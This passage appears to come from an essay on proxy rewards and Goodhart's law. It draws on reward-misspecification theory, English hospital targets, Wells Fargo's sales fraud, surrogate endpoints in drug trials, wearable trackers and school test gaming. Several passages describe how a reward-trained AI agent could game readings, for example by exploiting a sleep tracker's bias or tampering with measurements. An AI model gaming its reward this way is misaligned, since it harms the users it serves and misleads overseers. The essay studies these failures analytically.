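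Suppose the system is rewarded for revenue and engagement quality, which start at 1 each, but not for diversity and well-being, which start at 7 each, for a total of 16. As it shifts attention towards the rewarded pair, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four are at 5. The reward is still rising at that point, so the system keeps shifting attention. If diversity and well-being cannot go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 for each rewarded attribute and zero for the others. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that the total also ends below its starting level for every other pair of attributes the designers could have rewarded.

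The theorem's "any level" depends on how far the neglected attributes can fall. A fitness assistant cannot reduce its user's time with friends below zero hours, so that loss is limited. Savings can fall much further, because people can borrow. The theorem also describes an agent that never stops. An agent that stopped halfway, when all four attributes were at 5, would have done its user a lot of good.

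### Three remedies and what they require

In one of three remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out within their model, the robot must leave every attribute the reward leaves out exactly as it found it. Any rise in the reward is then a real gain for the user. But the robot would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

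Another remedy lets the user replace the reward or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing on its own, because the robot could destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in reward before the user could react. In the worst case, the best policy is to switch it off immediately. A useful guarantee is possible if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices anything unless doing so increases the reward. The user should then reward the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use up, and choose again before the situation has changed much.

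In the content example, the owners start with too little revenue and engagement quality, so they are right to reward those two. Once all four attributes reach 5, each is equally worth improving, and the owners should stop. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not interfere with their ability to change its reward. The users also have to notice how much they now value the attributes left out of the reward, here diversity and community well-being, which the designers omitted because they were hard to measure.

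The last remedy combines the other two. At each step, the user rewards only the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the robot holds the rest constant. This process converges on the best outcome the resources allow, but it needs the demanding assumptions of both other remedies.

Putting the real goal into the reward does not always protect it either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that also give a little weight to a means of reaching the goal. Suppose an assistant gets 100 points when its user takes a long-planned holiday, and 5 points for every week in which the user has enough savings to pay for one. After the holiday, the user needs fifty weeks to save up again. Taking the holiday whenever possible earns about 2 points a week on average, and never taking it earns 5. An agent that maximises its long-run average will advise the user to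 keep the money, even though a holiday earns twenty times as many points as a week of savings. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes income, stocks and exam results, which people mostly want as a means to something else.

### Hospital targets in England

Large organisations have often rewarded or penalised people based on measurements, and English hospitals are one of the best-documented cases. From 2001, the government gave every organisation in the National Health Service, the tax-funded health system, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of target, a few of which counted most. The government published the ratings, and managers who missed the key targets risked losing their jobs.

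*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports large improvements in reported performance. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some managed only 40 per cent, but by the end of 2002–03 the worst was close to 70. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 per cent of those on the list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, where governments had not adopted the regime.

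Bevan and Hood also found examples of all three ways a proxy can fail. One was measurement tampering. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance services that someone had "corrected" response times. Some services' records had a spike of calls at exactly eight minutes and a gap just after, which strongly suggests that staff had changed the times of calls that took slightly longer.

Emergency departments had more room to game their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could see them within four hours of entering the building. This may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other seriously ill people. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients into a bed within twelve hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while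 the government was measuring.

The most serious harm that Bevan and Hood describe came from neglect. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher. The reported waiting times were accurate, and new patients did see a doctor sooner.

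Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not establish how much of the improvement was genuine. Patient surveys give a partial answer because they served as an audit measure, a second measurement of the same goal that carries no reward. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap suggests that the official figures overstated performance, and the 8-point rise suggests that waits had still fallen.

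### Did the targets do more good than harm?

*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the targets caused the fall in waiting for planned treatment. It subtracted the change in Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but no comparable penalties, from the change in England. By this estimate, the targets and penalties cut the proportion of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, and the proportion waiting more than a year by close to 60 per cent.

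The earlier data could not reveal side effects of England's hospital waiting-time targets, so Propper, Sutton and colleagues looked for them in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008). They found that the average wait fell by 13 days and planned admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland. Emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays did not change, which suggests that hospitals did not achieve the shorter waits by cutting emergency care or discharging patients sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell faster in England than in Scotland, but this may have had other causes, because English hospitals under more pressure from the targets had about the same death rates as the rest.

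They did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could stop counting a patient's wait by suspending the patient as not ready for treatment or by removing them from the list. For each additional percentage point of patients at risk of missing the target, suspensions and removals each rose by 2 to 3 per cent, and admissions by just under 1 per cent. Admissions are much more numerous, so the real response of admitting more patients was still larger in absolute terms. Compared with a hospital under little pressure, one under heavy pressure admitted about 400 more patients a quarter, removed 180 more from the list and suspended 70 more.

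Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the four-hour emergency target using data from all 155 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the distortions that critics had predicted. In *Effort as Investment*, Friedman and Kelman examined a series of short-term performance incentives for British hospitals. Performance rose before, during and after the incentive periods, with little sign that unrewarded care suffered. They suggest that hospitals invested in skills and organisation, which continued to improve performance. In the worked example, this would mean increasing the total effort beyond ten units instead of only reallocating it.

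These results conflict with Bevan and Hood's cases less than they seem to. National statistics can miss serious harm to a few people. Twenty-five people losing their sight at one hospital would not affect death rates. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their quality measures are crude and cover only patients treated in hospital. They also note that the targets addressed a problem almost everyone agreed was bad. A hospital with some slack can shorten long queues without giving up much else, just as an agent that starts well inside its limits can improve the proxy and the goal together.

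Targets also need resources to produce improvement. According to the Nuffield Trust's *A decade of failure to uphold NHS patients' rights to timely care*, the health service last met a majority of its waiting targets in 2015. The Trust's researchers say the continued focus on targets, without the money or capacity to meet them, has distracted from measures that could have shortened waits.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

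The American bank Wells Fargo is a much worse case. From 1998, it focused more on selling extra products to existing customers and told investors that these sales showed how well it met customers' needs. It regularly published its "cross-sell metric", the average number of accounts and products per household. The metric was a plausible proxy for customer satisfaction, because people tend to buy more from a bank that serves them well.

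The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose facts the bank formally admitted, records what happened next. Managers judged branch staff partly on the number of products they sold, and raised the sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many in the bank thought the plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Thousands of employees responded with fraud, including forging signatures and opening accounts without customers' knowledge. The bank's staff called these practices "gaming", but many were measurement tampering, since the accounts were false records of sales.

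Employees also found ways around requirements meant to make the measure stricter. New accounts counted only if they contained money, so employees moved customers' money into them without permission, a practice known as "simulated funding". Bill-payment accounts counted only after a payment, so employees encouraged customers to make token payments. Some also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, partly so the bank couldn't reach them with satisfaction surveys. This made the surveys, which might have exposed the fraud, unreliable too.

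Wells Fargo then used the metric to set the next year's goals. When senior managers planned sales growth, they rarely allowed for the false accounts in the previous year's total, so past fraud raised the targets and pushed staff towards more fraud. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank, it cited the bank's own analysis that employees had opened more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorised (CFPB, 2016). Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed more than 5,300 people for such violations. It abandoned product sales goals in 2016 and agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

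Hospitals and bank branches both faced strong pressure to improve a number. The hospitals could do it honestly by treating more people, but Wells Fargo's staff had largely run out of willing customers. A health agent could also run out of honest options. In the first months, it could lower its user's resting heart rate by getting them to exercise more and sleep better. Once those gains run out, the remaining ways of lowering the reading are more likely to be tricks or to make something else worse for the user.

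### What carries over from employees to AI agents

Part of the economists' problem comes from fatigue, because a tired worker has to neglect one task to do another. Software doesn't get tired, and an agent can run as many copies as its owner will pay for, but the trade-off remains because the user's evenings and money are still limited. In the fitness example, the neglected things were part of the user's life, and an agent that did more would fill the evenings faster.

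The economists' main remedy, weak incentives, does not carry over directly to AI agents. Paying employees little for measured work is safe because they have other reasons to do their jobs well. An agent that learns from a single reward has no such reasons, and cutting that reward to a tenth does not change its preferences, because every policy's return shrinks in proportion. A constant reward would give it nothing to learn from. Weak incentives can work only if the agent has something else to weigh against the measure, such as a penalty for departing from a trusted policy.

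Professional norms are another difference. Bevan and Hood describe four types of manager, from "saints", who report their own failures, through "honest triers" and "reactive gamers", to "rational maniacs", who falsify data to hide what they do. Their example of a saint is a London hospital that suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. An agent built on a language model may start out with something like these norms, because it learned from human writing. But training on a measure works against these norms wherever following them lowers the score. Bevan and Hood warn that honest managers under targets may learn that honesty counts against them and start gaming, and in reinforcement learning the training procedure itself applies this pressure.

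Employees also stop when they have done enough. A hospital that has met its target has little reason to go further, and Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. Stopping there limits the damage to what the target doesn't measure, though economists usually count it as a flaw in targets because it wastes potential. An AI agent rewarded for every extra step in a step count has no such stopping point unless the designer adds one.

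Fear of dismissal and prosecution restrains people, though it did not prevent the fraud at Wells Fargo. An agent has no job or freedom to lose, but its developers can record everything it does, run the same agent through thousands of test cases, change its reward and retrain it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, an employer cannot see how workers spend their effort, but a developer often can see how an agent spends its effort. A log of the assistant's suggestions would show that it had booked walks for every evening of the month, but not that the user used to spend Thursdays with friends, unless someone had asked.

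If a developer finds a trick in one copy of an agent, retraining can remove it from every copy, whereas the health service would have had to correct each ambulance service separately. But the copies would also tend to adopt the same trick at once, while two-thirds of ambulance services showed no sign of altering their response times.

Inspection also depends on someone being willing to act on the findings. Wells Fargo's internal investigators were warning senior managers about the fraud by 2004, and one called it a "growing plague". But the sales figures supported what the managers were telling investors, and the sales goals stayed in place for another twelve years.

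## What happens when health readings are the target?

Doctors have long tried to improve body readings, and they have often checked whether patients did better as a result. A surrogate endpoint is a reading, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. Researchers use surrogates because the outcomes are slow to appear and rare. The same problem arises with health agents, because a user may have one heart attack in a lifetime, or none, but produces a resting heart rate every morning.

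Drug trials are relevant even to an agent that only gives advice, because many drugs reach the market because they improve a reading. Silver and Sutton's examples go beyond exercise tips and include an assistant that uses reports of headache pain to improve the medication it recommends.

### Prentice's criteria

Early definitions of a surrogate mostly required it to correlate well with the true outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) gives a stricter definition, in which a reading is a surrogate only if testing whether a treatment changes the reading is also a valid test of whether it changes the outcome.

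To make this checkable, he used the hazard, written λ (lambda). This is the rate at which an event such as death occurs at time t among people who have not yet had it. Let x be the treatment a person receives and S(t) the record of their readings up to time t. Prentice's two main conditions are

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

where the bar means "given". The second condition requires the reading to carry some information about risk. The first is much harder to meet. It requires that, for someone who already knows a patient's full record of readings, learning which treatment the patient had adds nothing about the patient's risk. Everything the treatment does to the outcome must therefore show up in the reading. Prentice adds a third condition to exclude treatments that change the reading in ways that happen to cancel out in the average risk.

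Suppose two people's resting heart rates fall from 75 to 65 beats per minute over a year, with identical records, but one took up running and the other took a pill. The first condition holds only if they now have the same risk of a heart attack, which is unlikely because running also affects blood pressure, weight and muscle.

Prentice stresses that whether a reading is a valid surrogate for a health outcome depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could help to compare two anti-smoking programmes, but would be useless for testing a drug meant to prevent lung cancer in some other way. This is a problem for an agent meant to discover new strategies, because each new strategy is another treatment, and the evidence that the reading is a valid surrogate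 comes from the old ones.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guidance paper for trial designers, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. One reason is that checking them requires data on the true outcome under each treatment, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so giving them to these patients seemed sensible. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives.

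The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). In 1,727 of them, a portable heart monitor showed that a drug had suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. The main trial therefore included only patients whose readings the drug could improve.

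The researchers stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* breaks the deaths down by cause. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems killed 17 patients on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The two groups did not differ in fainting, angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart), heart failure or further non-fatal heart attacks, so a system monitoring those warning signs would not have detected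 the danger. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

Irregular beats therefore did not meet Prentice's first condition for these drugs, which raised the risk of death in a way the monitor did not show. Researchers needed a placebo group to discover this, because some heart attack survivors die within a year whatever their doctor does. A doctor with thirty patients on flecainide would have expected about one death and seen two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent that learns from a single user has no comparison group, so it could miss the same kind of harm.

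### Resting heart rate in two groups of patients

Resting heart rate is the first reading on Silver and Sutton's list, and the drug ivabradine provides an unusually clean test of it as a target. Ivabradine slows the heart by acting on its natural pacemaker, without changing blood pressure or the strength of the heart's pumping. Exercise also lowers heart rate but has many other effects, whereas ivabradine changes little else. Its manufacturer, Servier, funded two large placebo-controlled trials in patients with a resting heart rate of at least 70 beats per minute.

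The SHIFT trial enrolled people whose hearts pumped weakly (Swedberg, Komajda, Bohm and colleagues, 2010, *Ivabradine and outcomes in chronic heart failure (SHIFT)*). The SIGNIFY trial enrolled people with narrowed heart arteries but normal pumping (Fox, Ford and colleagues, 2014, *Ivabradine in Stable Coronary Artery Disease without Clinical Heart Failure*).

| | SHIFT | SIGNIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,558 with heart failure | 19,102 with stable coronary disease |
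| Heart rate on drug and on placebo | 64.5 and 75.4 after one month | 60.7 and 70.6 after three months |
| Main outcome | Cardiovascular death or hospital admission for heart failure | Cardiovascular death or non-fatal heart attack |
| Share with that outcome, drug and placebo | 24% and 29% | 6.8% and 6.4% |

Ivabradine lowered heart rate by ten or eleven beats per minute in both trials. In patients with heart failure, that cut the risk of the main outcome by 18 per cent. The Doctor's Channel reports the researchers' estimate that treating 26 patients for a year prevents one death or admission. Most of the benefit came from fewer admissions. Deaths from heart failure also fell, from 151 to 113, but the American College of Cardiology's *Systolic Heart failure treatment with the IF inhibitor ivabradine Trial* (2012) reports no statistically significant drop in cardiovascular deaths overall.

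In coronary disease, the same improvement in heart rate brought no measurable benefit overall. The drug may even have harmed patients whose angina limited their daily activities. Among these 12,049 patients, 7.6 per cent of those on the drug died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, against 6.5 per cent on placebo. However, angina improved in 24 per cent of those on the drug, against 19 per cent on placebo. An agent that checked its heart-rate reward against how these patients felt would have found that the two agreed, despite the possible harm.

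Fox and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the harm, because the trial as a whole showed no significant effect. Genetic evidence also counts against a harmful effect. Some people carry a gene variant that slows the heart much as ivabradine does. *A genetic model of ivabradine recapitulates results from randomized clinical trials* reports that this variant protects against heart failure but does not affect the combined risk of cardiovascular death and heart attack. These findings match both trials' main results and show no sign of harm.

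Fox and colleagues suggest that slowing the heart helped patients with heart failure, but not those with stable coronary disease alone, because a fast heartbeat has different causes in the two conditions. In heart failure, stress hormones drive the heart harder, which damages it and weakens its pumping further, so slowing the heart may interrupt the cycle. In stable coronary disease without heart failure, that hormonal response is absent. They conclude that the raised heart rate there is "only a marker of risk", meaning that it accompanies the danger without contributing to it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism causal Goodhart.

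Fox and colleagues also suggest that the drug may have slowed the heart too much. SIGNIFY's doctors aimed for 55 to 60 beats per minute and used higher doses than are now recommended. According to *Heart rate modulation in stable coronary artery disease without clinical heart failure*, 30 per cent of treated patients reached a rate below 50. If risk rises again at very low heart rates, some patients may have lost the benefit of a slower heart when their rate fell too far, which would be extremal Goodhart. The trial cannot separate this explanation from the first, and they call for different precautions, since a minimum heart rate would solve only the second problem.

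SIGNIFY's origin also illustrates regressional Goodhart. An earlier ivabradine trial had shown no benefit, but when researchers reanalysed its data, patients with heart rates of 70 or more seemed to have done better. SIGNIFY was designed to confirm this and did not. Its designers calculated that they would need 16,850 patients for almost three years to be reasonably sure of detecting an 18 per cent fall in risk. A fitness assistant cannot detect an effect of that size by monitoring one user, even over a long period.

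### Sleep duration

The accuracy of a sleep reward depends first on the tracker. Sleep laboratories use polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle tone, while wrist-worn devices infer sleep from movement and pulse.

In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices*, Schyvens, Peters and colleagues (2025) had 62 adults spend a night in a laboratory wearing two to four devices each. All six models recognised more than 90 per cent of the time people were asleep, but only 29 to 52 per cent of the time they were awake. The models overstated total sleep by an average of 6 to 40 minutes, although for the two Fitbits the difference could have been chance. The Garmin band recorded about 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, compared with 42 in the laboratory recordings.

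The errors on a single night were much larger. The Apple Watch, which agreed best with the laboratory on sleep stages, should read between 38 minutes too low and 78 minutes too high on 95 per cent of nights. An agent could average out much of this error over several weeks, and Schyvens and colleagues consider the better devices adequate for tracking large, lasting changes. But averaging does not remove the bias towards counting wakefulness as sleep, and an agent can exploit that bias. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* explains that the trackers make this mistake mainly when someone lies awake without moving.

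For someone with insomnia, the easiest way to record more sleep on a sleep tracker is to go to bed early and lie still. Standard behavioural treatment instead asks patients to spend less time in bed and to get up when they cannot sleep, which usually means sleeping less for the first week or two. An agent rewarded for tracker readings over a short horizon would learn to avoid this treatment, even though it works.

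A second device is a weak check on the first. *Comparing wearable and nearable devices for sleep monitoring* compared a wrist device with a bedside radar in people's homes. The two agreed closely on total sleep across the group, but they differed by −74 to +67 minutes on individual nights and agreed poorly on time awake. Even the close agreement does not prove that either device is right, because both could be making the same error.

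Sleeping pills are a harder case because some of the extra sleep is real. *Sedative hypnotics in older people with insomnia* (Glass, Lanctôt and colleagues, 2005) pooled 24 trials with 2,417 participants aged 60 or over and found that sedatives added about 25 minutes of sleep a night. Estimates vary with the drug and the method. *Hypnotic drug risks of mortality, infection, depression, and cancer*, which argues against the pills, cites an analysis in which zolpidem and similar drugs added only 11 minutes on laboratory recordings, a gain that could be due to chance. But *Comparative effects of hypnotic agents on sleep architecture and respiratory outcomes*, which covers people with sleep apnoea, found that zolpidem and four other drugs did lengthen sleep. A wrist tracker would probably record a larger gain than a laboratory would, because sedated people move less.

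The extra minutes of sleep people get from sedatives do not reliably make their days better. In the trials that Glass and colleagues pooled, people on sedatives had more daytime fatigue and more problems with thinking, according to Walling's summary in *Tips from Other Journals*. They also had more falls and other serious accidents, but there were too few of these to rule out chance.

Sleeping pills may also change the sleep itself. In *Effect of chronic benzodiazepine and benzodiazepine receptor agonist use on sleep architecture*, Barbaux, Perrault and colleagues studied 101 people aged 55 to 80. Those who regularly took common types of sleeping pill had less deep sleep, and more of the lightest stage, than people with insomnia who did not take them. The study did not assign the pills at random, so worse sleepers may have been more likely to take them. Researchers can control which animals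 get a drug in mouse experiments. *Sleep‐Dependent Clearance of Brain Metabolites via the Glymphatic System* describes how zolpidem, a sleeping pill, reduced the flow of fluid that clears waste from the brains of sleeping mice. A reward based on hours asleep would not reflect these differences.

### Step counts

Steps are easier to measure than sleep, though an accurate step count assumes that the wearer is walking. *Determining a Likely Mechanism of Missingness in Repeated Measures Sleep Data* notes that Garmin devices count steps with high validity but measure heart rate and energy use less consistently.

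Some insurers offer cheaper cover or other rewards to customers who reach a daily step target. Online shops in China sell motorised cradles that rock a phone back and forth so that it counts steps, and in 2019 several news outlets reported that people were using them to earn insurance discounts. This is measurement tampering because the rocking falsifies the record of how far the phone's owner walked, even though the motion sensor works correctly.

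People who use a cradle to fake exercise readings know they have not exercised, and they do it for the money. A user who asks an assistant for help with fitness has no reason to cheat, so we can learn little about honest users from these cases. However, an agent rewarded for improving the readings does have an incentive to cheat.

### Agents that learn from health data

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to medicine some years before the current interest in grounded rewards. The best-known early system is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in Nature Medicine in 2018. It learned to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. The researchers could reward the outcome itself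 instead of a surrogate because many sepsis patients die within weeks.

That choice did not make the system's advice reliable, because it learned entirely from records of what doctors had already done. Komorowski and colleagues reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the system would have chosen. But doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, who often die anyway, so large doses look dangerous in the data, which can badly mislead a system trained on it. The same year, Omer Gottesman and colleagues reported that a system they trained on similar records recommended minimal treatment for some of the most severely ill patients. Hardly any such patients had gone without treatment, so the records held almost no evidence against this advice. They also found that estimates of a new policy's performance could depend on a handful of patients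 whose treatment happened to match it. An agent that acts and sees the results would avoid some of these problems, but it would have to test its ideas on people.

Some systems learn from health readings as they act. HeartSteps, a walking app developed by Susan Murphy, Predrag Klasnja and others, decides several times a day whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward is based on the number of steps the user takes in the next thirty minutes. This is a grounded reward in Silver and Sutton's sense, and the worst the app is likely to do is annoy the user, because it can only send a short message or stay silent. The reward is still an imperfect measure of activity, because a lunchtime walk that replaces an evening one gets full reward even though the user has walked no further that day.

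The large language models that now give health advice mostly learn from signals other than health readings. In 2025, Google researchers published a version of Gemini adapted for sleep and fitness coaching. It takes in data from wearables, but they trained its coaching on recommendations written by human experts and did not reward it for how its users later slept. Relying on expert judgement limits how good the coaching can become, but also protects against gaming the readings. Developers who want a system to learn dosing by trial and error have mostly started in simulation, as with the insulin agents that Pan and colleagues tested.

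### Readings that have worked as targets

Blood pressure is probably the most successful target in everyday medicine. In trials, several kinds of drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes and heart attacks, so the benefit does not depend on one drug's side effects. In HIV treatment, the amount of virus in the blood has become the standard measure of success because patients whose drugs keep it very low rarely develop AIDS. Both readings are close to the cause of harm, since high pressure damages arteries and the virus destroys immune cells. Step counts and hours of sleep are less directly linked to the diseases they help predict, and they can change for many reasons other than better health.

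Heart rate is also a treatment target in heart failure, within limits. *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure* reports that European regulators approved ivabradine for patients with weak pumping, a regular heart rhythm and a resting rate of at least 75, the group in which a further analysis of SHIFT found a survival benefit. It adds that guidelines reserve the drug for people who already take the highest dose they can tolerate of the usual heart-slowing drugs, or who cannot take them. Silver and Sutton propose fitting the reward function to each user, so it could include conditions like these, but someone would first have to run the trials that establish them.

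## What happens when exam results are the target?

Silver and Sutton suggest Spanish exam results as a reward for a language tutor. American public schools have already shown what happens to exam results under pressure. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) describes how states began to attach consequences to pupils' scores in the early 1990s. Texas rated each high school largely by the share of tenth-graders, aged about 16, who passed tests in maths, reading and writing. Local newspapers printed the ratings, and a school with the lowest rating could lose staff or close. The number of states with some form of school accountability rose from five in 1994 to 36 by 2000, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act then extended the approach nationwide.

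An exam result is a closer proxy for learning than a step count is for health, because someone who learns more Spanish will usually get a better mark. Schools still found several ways to raise results without teaching pupils more.

### How schools raised their results

Teachers can prepare pupils for a particular test instead of teaching the subject. This is easiest when the test is predictable, as in Texas, which published its questions after each exam and barely changed the content between 1994 and 1999. Daniel Koretz and colleagues showed in 1991 how narrow the resulting gains can be. When a school district replaced one standardised test with another, third-graders' maths scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave some classes the old test, and those pupils scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had. Teachers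 had apparently adapted their teaching to the test in use.

Ratings based on pass rates also encourage schools to focus on pupils near the pass mark, because extra teaching cannot raise the pass rate if it goes to pupils who will pass anyway or who have no chance. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines Chicago, which introduced its own accountability reforms in 1996 and came under the federal law in 2002. Both times, reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. A press report quoted in a presentation of this work describes school staff having to "cross off the kids who would never pass", along with those who would pass if they took the test the next day, and work with the rest. An AI tutor rewarded for the number of its users who pass would have the same incentive.

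Some schools changed who sat the test. Deming and colleagues cite studies in which Texas schools held weak pupils back a year, encouraged them to drop out, or exempted them from the test by classifying them as needing special education. Every remaining score may be accurate, but the pass rate describes a different group of pupils. English hospitals did something similar when they took patients off their waiting lists.

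### How two economists caught teachers changing answers

Teachers can also tamper with the measurement directly. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for this in Chicago, using pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test given between 1993 and 2000. They couldn't check the answer sheets for rubbed-out marks, so they looked for two other signs of tampering.

One sign was a class whose scores jumped and then fell back, since pupils keep what they have learned but not the marks a teacher added for them. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all the others and calculated

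S = g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

where g₁ is the class's rank this year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and g₂ is the rank of the same pupils' gain the following year. A class that ranks 0.98 and then 0.05 gets 1.86 out of a possible 2. A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.98 and then 0.50, which gives 1.21.

The other sign was an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to correct the same run of questions on many sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also checked how closely answers matched across the class, how much this varied between questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

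Odd answers and a jump and fall in scores can each have an innocent cause, but in an honest classroom the two have little to do with each other. Over most of the range, classrooms with odder answers were only slightly more likely to show a jump and fall. Among the classrooms with the oddest answers, the likelihood rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt counted the excess above the trend in the other classrooms as cheating. By this method, they estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated on at least one of the four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classrooms each year, depending on where they set the thresholds.

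The Chicago school system then let Jacob and Levitt retest some classes under controlled conditions. Scores fell sharply in the classes they suspected of cheating, while the other classes kept their gains. The true rate of cheating is probably higher than the estimate, because the method misses small cases. When they simulated cheating by correcting three answers in a row for a quarter of the students in a class, they detected it only 4 per cent of the time.

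Cheating also responded to incentives. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms, where the pressure had increased most, but not in others. However, it accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the city's overall test-score gains, according to the Chicago Reporter's coverage of early results from the research.

### Score inflation and how to find it

Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in what pupils know. Researchers detect it by comparing scores on the high-stakes test with scores on an audit test, which covers the same subject but has no consequences for the school. If pupils have learned the subject, their scores should rise on both. In the United States, the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test taken by samples of pupils.

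Kentucky gave schools cash rewards or sanctions based on their state test scores. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared those scores with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but did not rise on NAEP. In maths, gains between 1992 and 1996 were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) also found much larger gains on the Texas state test than on NAEP. The gap between white and minority pupils narrowed a great deal on the state test but not on NAEP.

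The difference between the two tests reflects more than inflation. They never cover quite the same material, so some of the extra gain may be real learning of things that only the state test includes. Pupils also have less reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. In Texas, the state test became easier between 1995 and 1998, as Deming and colleagues note, and this may account for part of the rise there.

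Audit tests have sometimes shown that pupils did learn more. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated in 2011 that No Child Left Behind raised fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but found no effect on reading. Deming and colleagues cite studies of several states that found similar gains on low-stakes tests.

### What happened to the pupils in Texas

All tests are proxies for what parents and governments want from schools. Deming and colleagues therefore followed nearly 890,000 Texas pupils from ninth grade, which they started between 1995 and 1999, through college and into work.

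Deming and colleagues couldn't compare pupils who had faced accountability with pupils who hadn't, because the whole state adopted it at once. Instead, they compared year groups within the same school whose risk of a "Low-Performing" rating differed because the standard kept rising. To avoid that rating, a school needed a pass rate of 25 per cent in 1995 and 5 points more each year, up to 50 per cent in 2000. A school where about 37 per cent of pupils were likely to pass was safe in 1996, when the standard was 30 per cent, but in danger in 1998, when it was 40.

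Pupils did better when their school was at risk of the lowest rating. They were 0.8 percentage points more likely to pass the tenth-grade maths exam on time, and they took more maths, including courses beyond the level of the exam. They were also 0.6 points more likely to go to a four-year college, compared with 28 per cent of pupils overall, and about 0.4 points more likely to earn a degree, compared with 13 per cent overall. At 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. These average effects are small, but almost all of the benefit went to pupils who had arrived with low scores. Deming and colleagues compare the effect on earnings to that of having a much better than average teacher.

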